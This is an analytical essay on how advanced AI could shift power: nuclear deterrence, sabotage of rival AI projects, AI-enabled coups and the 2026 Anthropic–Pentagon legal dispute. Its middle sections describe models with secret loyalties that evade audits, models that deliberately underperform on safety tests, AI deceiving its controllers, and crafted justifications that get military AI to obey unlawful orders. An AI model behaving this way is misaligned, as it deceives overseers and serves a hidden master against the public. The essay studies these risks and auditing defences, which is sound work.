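One surviving warhead may be enough to deter, because the attacker weighs the loss against what it hopes to gain. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) observes that the United States might win an all-out war with China but is not willing to risk losing a major American city to do so. A surviving warhead might not destroy a city, since it still has to be launched and reach its target, but the attacking government has to decide without knowing the outcome and cannot rehearse the attack. Fearon argues that no AI could reliably estimate the odds of success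 for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that no one can test under real conditions.

Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident that deterrence would survive. They list several ways AI might undermine it, including sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and reveal submarines, systems that locate every mobile launcher, and a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survive a first strike. These would work best together. If a first strike destroys 90% of 200 warheads and missile defences stop 90% of the rest, about two get through.

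Defenders would respond, and most of their options are cheaper than the attacker's. If the attacker cannot tell 200 real warheads from 800 decoys, it has to hit 1,000 targets. Submarines could patrol Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy ships. A state that feared missile defences could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance. To protect its command system, it could isolate the system further from outside networks and use codes printed on paper. Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data needed for a perfect first strike may be beyond any computer, however intelligent its software.

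This reassurance has two weak points. First, Fearon claims only that well-designed nuclear forces would survive, and some of the defences he describes would take years to build. Slow production protects a follower from the leader's new weapons, but it also delays the follower's new submarines. Second, he admits that he has no answer to an AI that could identify the officers who control the weapons and then brainwash or blackmail them. He adds that a country facing that kind of AI would have even worse problems than the loss of its deterrent.

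A leader's improved chances could be dangerous even if no government would calmly plan a first strike. In a crisis, each side may fear that the other is about to strike first, and anything that makes a first strike look more promising increases that fear.

### Is superiority enough without dominance?

The sceptics' strongest evidence is that nuclear-armed states have little to fear from far stronger ones. North Korea has 7% of America's population, a tiny fraction of its wealth and thousands fewer warheads, yet the United States has been unable to remove the Kim government or stop its weapons programme. Fearon compares a war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may therefore prevail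 even if its army is weaker.

Political will matters in smaller wars too. The United States was far better armed than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, yet it left both countries without winning. Better AI might have found more targets or cut American losses, but it probably would not have made the outcome matter as much to American voters as it did to the people American troops were fighting.

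But only nine states have nuclear weapons. The others have to rely on their armed forces, their allies or the restraint of whoever leads in AI. Fearon excludes these states from his argument, along with territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. He mentions the possibility that China could use AI-directed missiles to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A leader in AI that cannot conquer a nuclear rival may still be able to take what it wants from that rival's partners.

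A country with a lead in AI may not need to invade anyone. A defence ministry whose AI plans an attack on a neighbour's electricity grid could turn the power off for a day, turn it back on, and ask for a change to the border. If the neighbour believes the ministry can do this again whenever it likes, it may give in. But each demonstration also reveals a flaw that the neighbour's engineers can repair, so the ministry has to keep finding new ones. It could do this if its AI finds flaws faster than the neighbour's AI can fix them.

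The most plausible danger over the next few years is therefore that a leading state may be able to coerce many non-nuclear countries at little risk to itself. This would be serious, but it would fall short of world domination, because other nuclear powers could refuse its demands on anything they would risk a nuclear war over. A company would find such coercion harder than a state would because, as Christiano argues, somebody with an army could confiscate its assets.

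### What would rivals do about a growing lead?

Rivals would have a motive to act before the lead became decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using this motive to create stability. They call the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. If every major power can sabotage the others' most threatening AI projects, each will expect to lose any project that aims at a monopoly, so none will attempt one.

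Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage as a ladder that starts with spying and moves on to covert damage, such as corrupting the data on which a rival trains its model. A state can then openly attack a data centre's power or cooling supply and, as a last resort, bomb it or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. They think states can already sabotage each other's AI projects in these ways, because data centres are so hard to protect. Existing defences cannot stop a hypersonic missile from hitting one above ground. An underground one might take three to five times as long to build, and would raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. To prevent a wider war, they want governments to agree on what each rung of the ladder means, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks one that only serves ordinary customers.

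Their historical examples only partly support the idea. The Stuxnet computer worm, which aimed to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, shows that states do sabotage one another's weapons programmes. But they also mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. So a state may decide against an attack even when a rival is about to acquire nuclear weapons.

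Sabotage also becomes a weaker deterrent the better it is hidden. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as an advantage that training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, because this helps conceal sabotage. But a government that thinks a software bug caused its model to fail has no new reason to fear its rivals. It may also mistake a real bug for sabotage and retaliate. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, notes that covert attacks are hard to attribute, which makes it harder to deter them with threats of punishment. A rival might also fail to notice a dangerous project in time, particularly if the leading developers stop releasing their best models.

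If Fearon is right that AI will not overcome nuclear deterrence, states have much less reason to attack a data centre. But a state that wrongly thinks it is about to lose its deterrent may attack anyway. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before very capable AI arrives, and that faster, more open development might reduce the danger by shortening that period. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. Openness could help with the uncertainty Kreps describes without faster development.

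### The argument that a race defeats itself

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a project modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Katzke and Futerman argue against a race for superintelligence using its supporters' assumptions that the first state to get it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. On these assumptions, a state that starts racing gives its rivals a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. If the rivals fail to stop it, the state has to keep control of a system that it developed in a hurry and believes could defeat a superpower's army. If it succeeds, whoever controls the system may be strong enough to ignore the country's constitution.

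If the assumptions are false, a state gains much less by being first and has less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman object to a race to superintelligence, but not to a state trying to stay ahead in technology generally.

They conclude that the powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it could be confident that the others would too. Suppose each of two states gives mutual restraint a value of 4, racing alone 3, a race between both 2, and holding back while the other races 1. If a state thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival will hold back, restraint is worth 3.1 on average and racing 2.7. If it thinks the chance is only 30%, restraint is worth 1.9 and racing 2.3. Restraint is the better choice when the chance is above 50%, so inspections could prevent a race by raising each side's confidence in the other above that level.

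If racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3, however, the state does better to race no matter what its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and confidence that the rival will hold back no longer gives the state a reason to hold back too. Supporters of a race think winning is worth that much, while Katzke and Futerman think its dangers make it worth less.

They are also optimistic about inspections, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, and that inspectors would have to see many military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. The companies that train today's most capable models also sell them to the public, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's view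 for now.

Katzke and Futerman treat the state as a single actor that wants to survive, and count the concentration of power at home among the drawbacks of winning. It is a drawback for citizens, but it might be the main attraction for the president, general or chief executive who would end up in control, and that person may also decide whether to race.

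## How could AI free leaders from the people who now restrain them?

Every ruler depends on soldiers, officials and workers to arrest crowds, collect taxes and keep the trains running. These people can refuse, work slowly, resign or tell a journalist, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate.

East Germany's rulers ran into this problem in Leipzig on 9 October 1989. They had openly threatened to use firearms against that Monday's protesters, and Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* describes hospitals clearing whole wards and preparing extra blood. According to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*, at least 70,000 people marched anyway, and 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting for them. Some ruling-party representatives called for moderation. The museum also records that the police chief suggested a retreat and that the party leader,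 Erich Honecker, was not available in Berlin. The security forces withdrew, and protests spread across the country.

The marchers in Leipzig outnumbered the commanders' men almost nine to one, and the commanders decided against using force. This was not a mutiny; with Honecker out of reach, the decision was theirs. A head of state who could send armed robots directly would not have needed the commanders' agreement, and being outnumbered would not have deterred the robots.

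Having the army's support may not be enough to govern. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives the example of Ghana in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast. Officers there took power in a coup but later handed it back to a more democratic government, because so many people were dissatisfied and the country could not function well without their cooperation. Davidson worries that a future junta could replace people who stop cooperating with AI systems that do their work.

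### Why do soldiers go along with a coup?

In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. According to a review in War on the Rocks, he treats coups as coordination games, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the other officers will do. Few officers want to fight their own countrymen, and none wants to be on the losing side. Singh rejects the usual comparisons of coups with battles, which the stronger side wins, and with violent elections, which the more popular side wins.

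Suppose an officer prefers the government to the plotters. She gives backing the government a value of 2 if it wins, backing the plotters a value of 1 if they win, and being on the losing side a value of −5. If she thinks the coup has a chance *q* of succeeding, her choices are worth

backing the government: 2(1 − q) − 5q

backing the coup: q − 5(1 − q)

Backing the coup is worth more to her once *q* is above 7/13, or about 54%. If she had no preference, the threshold would be 50%. Her loyalty to the government therefore matters far less than her guess about who will win.

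Plotters try to change that guess. They bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. They seize the radio station and announce that they have won. Sometimes they gather the top commanders, tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, each commander has a reason to think the others support the coup. A minority of the army can therefore defeat a majority that would rather keep the government.

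Someone who controlled the officers' information could do this much faster. In their 2025 report, *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar imagine an army in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few plotters hack the adviser and use it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

Armed robots would also help the plotters because nobody has to persuade them. Davidson told AXRP that it might be enough for 10% of an army's AI systems to obey the plotters if the other 90% were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Building them to do nothing would let whoever moved first take the country, even though it seems safe when a machine cannot tell who is in the right.

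### AI that openly serves one leader

*AI-enabled coups* identifies three things that would make coups easier: an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI. The paper assumes AI that can strategize and do physical work.

Heads of state, generals and the chief executives of AI companies already give orders to thousands of people, and any of them could openly ask for loyal AI workers that are less likely than people to refuse orders on moral grounds. If AI replaced their subordinates, soldiers could no longer refuse to fire, officials could no longer object or leak information, and strikes would lose much of their power. After a coup, the new ruler could use AI to replace even the allies who helped carry it out.

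Replacing people with AI also creates a workforce that tends to obey or refuse together. Suppose a plan needs 100 officials, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing in public. The chance that at least one refuses is 99.4%. If copies of a single model do all 100 jobs and respond to the order in the same way, the chance that any of them refuses is 5%. This example exaggerates the difference, because people often keep quiet when their colleagues do, and copies of a model sometimes give different answers. But a leader still runs a much bigger risk of public refusal when relying on 100 people than when relying on one model.

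To replace the people who now restrain leaders, machines would have to do their whole jobs, including the physical work. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. It acknowledges that robots must improve a lot before they match people at every task.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give several reasons why a leader might get personal obedience from military AI, even though anyone buying it for an army would presumably want it to obey the law. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for checking that they are legal, so a president can present personal obedience as the normal arrangement. It is also hard to write a rule that makes AI refuse illegal orders, because an AI may lack the information to tell whether an order is illegal, and in a constitutional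 crisis the authorities themselves disagree about what the law is. In one of their scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and the robots then carry out some of his illegal orders.

Davidson thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control over the army. But its framers did not foresee a robot army, and he said on AXRP that he could not be confident that the text, read line by line, would forbid one that obeyed only the president.

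### AI with a secret loyalty

An AI with a secret loyalty would appear to serve the institution that uses it while advancing someone else's interests. The head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to want one, because a president can often demand loyalty openly. A senior employee, an official or a foreign government might also try to create one. Secrecy would take away the veto of the company's own staff, who might otherwise raise the alarm, and of the army's buyers, who would reject a system they knew to be disloyal.

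*AI-enabled coups* acknowledges that it would be very hard today to build a hidden loyalty into an AI without anyone noticing. It would become easier if AI systems took over the company's research, because few employees would be watching and one secretly loyal generation of AI could pass its loyalty on to the next. The army's inspectors might check the systems years too late to catch it.

Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to stage a coup, and he suggested two reasons. Weapons need soldiers to operate them, and soldiers are loyal to the law rather than to the manufacturer. An army also buys from several companies, which would all have to conspire. AI could remove both obstacles if the weapons operate themselves and one company's AI designs most of them.

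Davidson still thinks the company would face serious technical problems. It could not know what tests people might invent later, and anyone who had kept a copy of the model might expose the plot five years on. The army would also use hundreds of specialised AI systems rather than one general model. The company would have to build the loyalty into enough of them despite contractors who check designs and security staff who look for foreign sabotage. He told AXRP that this might prove impossible.

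### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

Researchers have started to create models with hidden aims to test whether auditors can find them. In a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, teams of people investigated a model that secretly aimed to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. The teams' access to the model varied, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) notes that questioning the model alone never worked under realistic conditions, whereas tools for reading its internal workings could recover the aim.

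Four teams and one model are a small sample. *AuditBench* contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor is also an AI, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It makes ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the run counts as a success if any guess is right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone. The most useful extra tool has a second AI write many varied pieces of text for the model to continue, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average across all tools was only 22.2%, and no tool beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

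Repeating the same audit would not necessarily help. The auditor detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs using only conversation, but detected one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. With better tools, it detected the same bias in 15 of 16 runs, so when an auditor keeps failing, changing the method may help more than trying again.

A model's loyalty to one person may be harder to detect. Lamerton and Roger studied models loyal to a particular politician. Their fixed set of outside tests detected nothing unless the auditors knew whose interests to test for, and little even then. Screening the training data did flag suspicious examples.

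Only a few executives and officials have enough control over a leading model to use it in a coup, so an auditor would have a fairly short list of suspects. But the same people may control the training data and decide who can examine it. Outsiders may also struggle to discover how capable a model is. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another 2025 auditing exercise in which outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. A secretly loyal model could also underperform on safety tests and use its full abilities only for the person it serves.

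These success rates may not apply to a real plot. The AI auditor knew there was something to find, which a real auditor would not, and *AuditBench* gave each model its behaviour through narrow extra training, which may have left clearer traces than a more gradual process would. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it came out in 2025, and a stronger auditor might do better. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that the company with the best AI could hide a loyalty from auditors who have to search with weaker AI, though they do not claim that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding it.

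### AI that nobody else can use

A small group could also gain power by having much better AI than anyone who might stop it, even if the army and civil service used no AI. *AI-enabled coups* predicts that access to the best AI will narrow within companies as well as between them. Employees currently use their company's strongest models because they need them for research. If AI does the research, employees will no longer need that access, and the company will have a security reason to restrict it further. A chief executive could still demand unrestricted access on grounds of productivity, and a president could demand it on grounds of national security.

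A leader with exclusive access to a highly capable AI would be harder to outmanoeuvre, which would weaken opposition politicians, lawyers who challenge decrees, and others who now restrain leaders that way. Exclusive access would also shut out employees who might otherwise notice what the leader was asking the AI to do. It would only give a leader this much power if the AI were much better than people, and than other people's AI, at political strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. Davidson expects AI to reach that level in persuasion before strategy, because models learn from many conversations that show what persuades people, but history contains few clear experiments on which political plans work.

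A leader with such an adviser would probably start by asking how to get loyal AI into the army. Davidson told AXRP that he was much less sure whether exclusive access could produce a coup without this step. In principle, the leader might use a few automated factories to build a secret arsenal, but Davidson acknowledged that this depends on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence.

### From loyal AI to a seizure of power

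The quickest way to take power with AI is a military coup. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, though they have been rare in mature democracies. Once an army has autonomous weapons, a commander could order a coup if the weapons obey him, as could someone who secretly controls them. Anyone else would have to hack them. *AI-enabled coups* points out that if one company's AI designed most of the weapons in a hurry, they may share the same flaws, which could let a small group hack thousands of them at once.

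A leader without an army might build one. In the report's example, a company's AI automates its research and then its factories, and the company grows so rich that the government tries to break it up. The chief executive orders his robots to make thousands of tiny drones, which disable the country's military and political leaders and then patrol the capital. At present, building such a force would take thousands of workers several years, and someone would reveal the plan. Replacing those workers with robots would prevent such leaks, but the factories would still need land, materials and electricity, which a suspicious government could notice and cut off. This route seems the least likely of the three until robots can build new factories very quickly.

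An elected leader can also remove checks on their power gradually. Davidson gives the examples of Hungary and Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades before it became authoritarian. He says that such takeovers are rare, but that many people worry about them even before considering AI.

### One president, four years

Suppose a president has just won a fair election and wants to make sure she wins the next one. The law already lets the tax authority investigate any business, but it only has enough staff to investigate one in fifty. In her first year, the president gives the authority AI investigators that can examine every business, and asks them to begin with the opposition's donors. Human investigators might have refused or leaked the list. With AI investigators, the head of the authority can still object, and so can the AI if its developer has trained it to. Judges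 can hear appeals, but each case they see is a lawful investigation of one business, which may not reveal that the president is targeting her opponents.

In her second year, the president replaces a third of the civil service with AI and announces the savings. When she wants 200,000 names removed from the electoral register, she no longer needs clerks to delete them. The election commissioners can still stop her, and opposition parties can use their own AI to compare the old and new registers. But by now the state gets much of its revenue from a few AI companies, so she has less to lose by angering other taxpayers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals are less responsive to their citizens because they don't need their taxes.

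A president faces a border crisis in her third year and asks for armed drones under the commander-in-chief's direct control. Legislators have to fund them, procurement officials have to write the specification, a company has to supply the software, and a court may hear a challenge. Any of these people could insist that several officers approve the use of large groups of drones, which would make the president much less dangerous. She tells them there is no time and that soldiers have always obeyed the commander-in-chief.

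In the president's fourth year, a court orders her to restore the missing voters, and she ignores the order. A crowd fills the capital, as one filled Leipzig, but this time no police chief has to decide whether to advance. Drones block the streets and tell everyone to go home. They probably don't shoot, because, as Davidson says, a leader in this position wants to look legitimate. The army's human soldiers outnumber the drones and dislike what they see, but each general has to guess whether the others will act, and the president already controls the capital.

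Mechanics can still refuse to service the drones, power workers can still strike, and the generals may manage to coordinate. But most of the refusals that would once have stopped the leader at the last moment now have to come much earlier, when the state is buying its AI and deciding whom it obeys. The people who could stop her at that stage are looking at a contract, and it is much harder for them to see what is going on than for a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd.

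### Armies will need people for years

No army is close to running without people. The president's drones need fuel, ammunition and repairs, and human soldiers would still outnumber them for years after the drones arrived. But Davidson and his co-authors argue that she only needs to automate enough of the army to take the capital while everyone else hesitates.

This is a good reply about taking power, but it does not show that she could keep it. Davidson accepts that a minority would lose to two-thirds of the army if those soldiers knew they all supported the government. Even with the army on her side, she might face the problem that Ghana's officers faced, because a few thousand drones cannot run hospitals or grow food. She would need much less automation to seize power than to rule without everyone else's help. In the years between the two, soldiers could still overthrow her and workers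 could still make the country ungovernable, though she could use that time to replace them.

Democratic leaders today also have little reason to expect their armies to help with a coup. Davidson describes US military personnel as strongly opposed to breaking the law and confident that their colleagues are too. By Singh's logic, that confidence helps protect against a coup, because a plotter has to overcome it before anyone will join. Automation could weaken this protection well before it replaces most soldiers, if officers no longer know how the machines in the next unit will behave.

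### Opponents will have AI too

Filan also asked why other people could not use their own AI to stop the plot. Davidson answered that having AI does not give them authority over the machines that matter. An opposition party with an excellent model cannot install it in the army's drones, and the model has no legal power to issue a permit or arrest anyone.

He is right about the drones, but the argument is less convincing for the earlier stages of the president's plan, when the contest is over elections, court cases and public opinion. In those stages, her opponents need good advice more than hardware, and open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. An opposition party using a model a few months behind the best could probably notice 200,000 missing voters. The party would be in more trouble if the president's lead in AI became very large, or if she could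 make the AI companies refuse to serve her opponents.

### The AI might refuse, or keep the power for itself

If developers train AI to refuse unlawful orders, a coup might fail because the machines will not take part. A whole army of such machines would be much harder to corrupt than an army of people, as all the copies would refuse together. (Whether a government can be made to buy a model that may refuse its orders is a separate legal dispute.)

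The main difficulty is that a leader can often make each step legal, or at least arguably legal. None of the president's tax investigations, for example, was illegal. *AI-enabled coups* adds that a military leader could use AI to write a justification that the army's AI systems would accept, and a justification that works on one copy of a system may work on every copy.

Someone also has to decide what the law means in a crisis. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people gain enormous power. If it always obeys the supreme court, the judges could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading, it may accept a loophole that no sensible person would. The paper does not fully endorse any of these options, and recommends testing models on a very large number of awkward cases before anyone depends on the models.

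Filan worried about the opposite failure, in which AI enforces the law too well. The United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally. Davidson conceded that an automated army loyal to current law might prevent good changes as well as bad ones. If California declared independence unlawfully but with broad support, today's soldiers would decide how to respond at the time, whereas the designers of an automated army would have largely decided years earlier, perhaps without realizing it.

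The plotters might also lose control of their AI. An AI that can deceive a whole government for them could also be deceiving them, and Filan suggested that a company chief with a comfortable life might not accept even a one-in-twenty chance of this. Davidson replied that the chief might have run much better tests than any outsider and might already have decided that the model was safe enough to sell, in which case making it loyal to him might not seem to add much risk. But Davidson conceded that a company attempting a coup would want to spread its AI through the army faster than its competitors, so an executive who feared losing control would have a reason to hold back.

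However, the fear of losing power to an AI deters only leaders who feel it. A president who wrongly trusts her AI can still use it to destroy the country's institutions, and the citizens will have lost their democracy whether or not she later loses power to the AI.

### How likely does Davidson think it is?

Davidson told AXRP that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". He explained it by imagining two uncertain steps, such as a leader being willing to do something outrageous and the plan then working, each with a 40% chance, for a combined chance of 16%. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since either a company or a president might attempt a coup.

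Davidson thinks the risk is greater in countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders have already removed many of the checks that an American president would have to overcome. AI could make the existing ruler's position permanent there without anything that people would call a coup. Davidson said he sometimes felt hopeless about preventing that.

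## Who commands frontier AI today, the companies or the state?

Davidson's estimate covers plots by presidents and by companies. An American president commands an army but has to get AI from a company, whose chief executive has no army in which to deploy it. In 2026 a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how far either side could go without the other.

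A frontier developer controls its models' weights, the trained parameters needed to run them. It also decides how to train each model, which customers to serve and which uses its terms prohibit. A government can choose its suppliers, decide who may handle classified information, force companies to produce what it needs and, as a last resort, send police or soldiers.

Much of the developer's control ends when it hands the model over. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes this for Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security users. Once the Pentagon has the model, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see what anyone asks it. A monitoring tool gives each request a risk score, but it cannot block requests and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's limits on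 military use are therefore contractual promises that it has no technical means of enforcing. Its control comes mainly from training, which influences what the model will refuse, and from deciding whether to supply the next one.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into its operations. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

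In autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's new title for the secretary of defense), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon AI contract.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On autonomous weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI made possible practices that existing law was not written to address. Better models would weaken the objection about reliability, but they would strengthen the one about surveillance by making more such practices possible.

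Suppose a country has 100 million adults, and an analyst needs twenty minutes to profile one of them from records the government may lawfully read. Profiling everybody would take nearly 17,000 analysts working for a year, so legislators never had to decide whether to forbid it. If a model can do the same work in a week, the government can profile everybody without breaking a law.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the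 Pentagon would be calling Anthropic a security risk in one case and essential in the other.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months.

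The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum from Michael dated 2 March. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, again when it sought an "approval role" in operations, and further as it became hostile "through the press". Michael later explained that the approval role referred to a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. On 4 March, two days after the date on the memorandum, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about their draft contract.

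### Why did two courts reach opposite results?

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. Lin heard one in California. The other went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which decided it in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

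| | California | Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act on supply-chain security |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do to the system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
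| Must the government show a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Result | Designation struck down on 27 August | Exclusion upheld on 25 September |

Lin held that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk under the first law, and that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a hearing before punishing it. Her main evidence was that officials had threatened to force Anthropic to supply a product they then called a threat, had kept negotiating after the designation, and were still discussing work with the company on its newer model, Mythos. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic, but not to use national security as "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

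Katsas did not dispute that Anthropic had acted in good faith. He held that the 2018 act depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and on his reading that is enough to "manipulate" Claude's design. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. The court relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and its theoretical ability to supply updates. It also cited cases in which Claude had refused requests from government users, though Anthropic had since resolved those cases.

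The court was right that a developer influences its model through training, but every developer does this, so the same reasoning applies to all of them. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If every supplier can manipulate its product in this sense, the law does little to limit which suppliers a secretary may exclude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests that the law could even cover an ordinary software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

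Henderson thought the majority had read "otherwise manipulate" out of context. The phrase follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so she thought it should mean something similarly hostile or deceptive. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor whose restrictions it disliked, even if those restrictions were lawful and honestly applied. At oral argument in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

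The courts also drew opposite conclusions about free speech from much the same history. Lin attributed the punishment to Anthropic's public criticism, because the Pentagon had accepted the company's restrictions for two years without calling it untrustworthy. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years, and attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal of the contract term. The criticism and the refusal came within a few months of each other, and Michael complained about both in his memorandum.

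However, the two courts were judging somewhat different acts. Hegseth's first order would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to do its accounts. That protects no military computer and looks much more like punishment. The appeals court had to consider only Claude's exclusion from defence work, and a dispute over the terms of that work explains that exclusion more naturally.

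### What is left of the ban?

The Pentagon may still remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic do not stand. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reports that Lin also ruled against eight other agencies that had stopped using Anthropic's products.

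On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling, even though Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026).

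As of 20 November, the full D.C. Circuit had not announced whether it would rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are thin evidence for a forecast, but they show that a panel ruling for the executive may not be final.

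### Should a supplier be able to limit lawful military action?

The government's case starts from the fact that Americans can vote out a president but not the head of Anthropic. If Congress allows a weapon and military lawyers approve its use, it is hard to see why a company's board should have the last word. Anyone who defends Anthropic's limits because they are good still needs to explain why another company shouldn't impose bad ones. That company might, for example, forbid uses that threaten its investors' business in China.

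Supplier restrictions could also delay urgent military action. Suppose 200 drones are approaching a base at night, and the supplier's terms require a person to approve every shot. The commander believes that the law allows automatic fire, but under terms like those Michael described he would first have to telephone the supplier. Thayer (2026) makes the general point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but not that a supplier the military depends on may keep control over lawful uses. Anthropic's own warnings about AI also support the government's case, because an army can reasonably worry about a product that may behave unpredictably.

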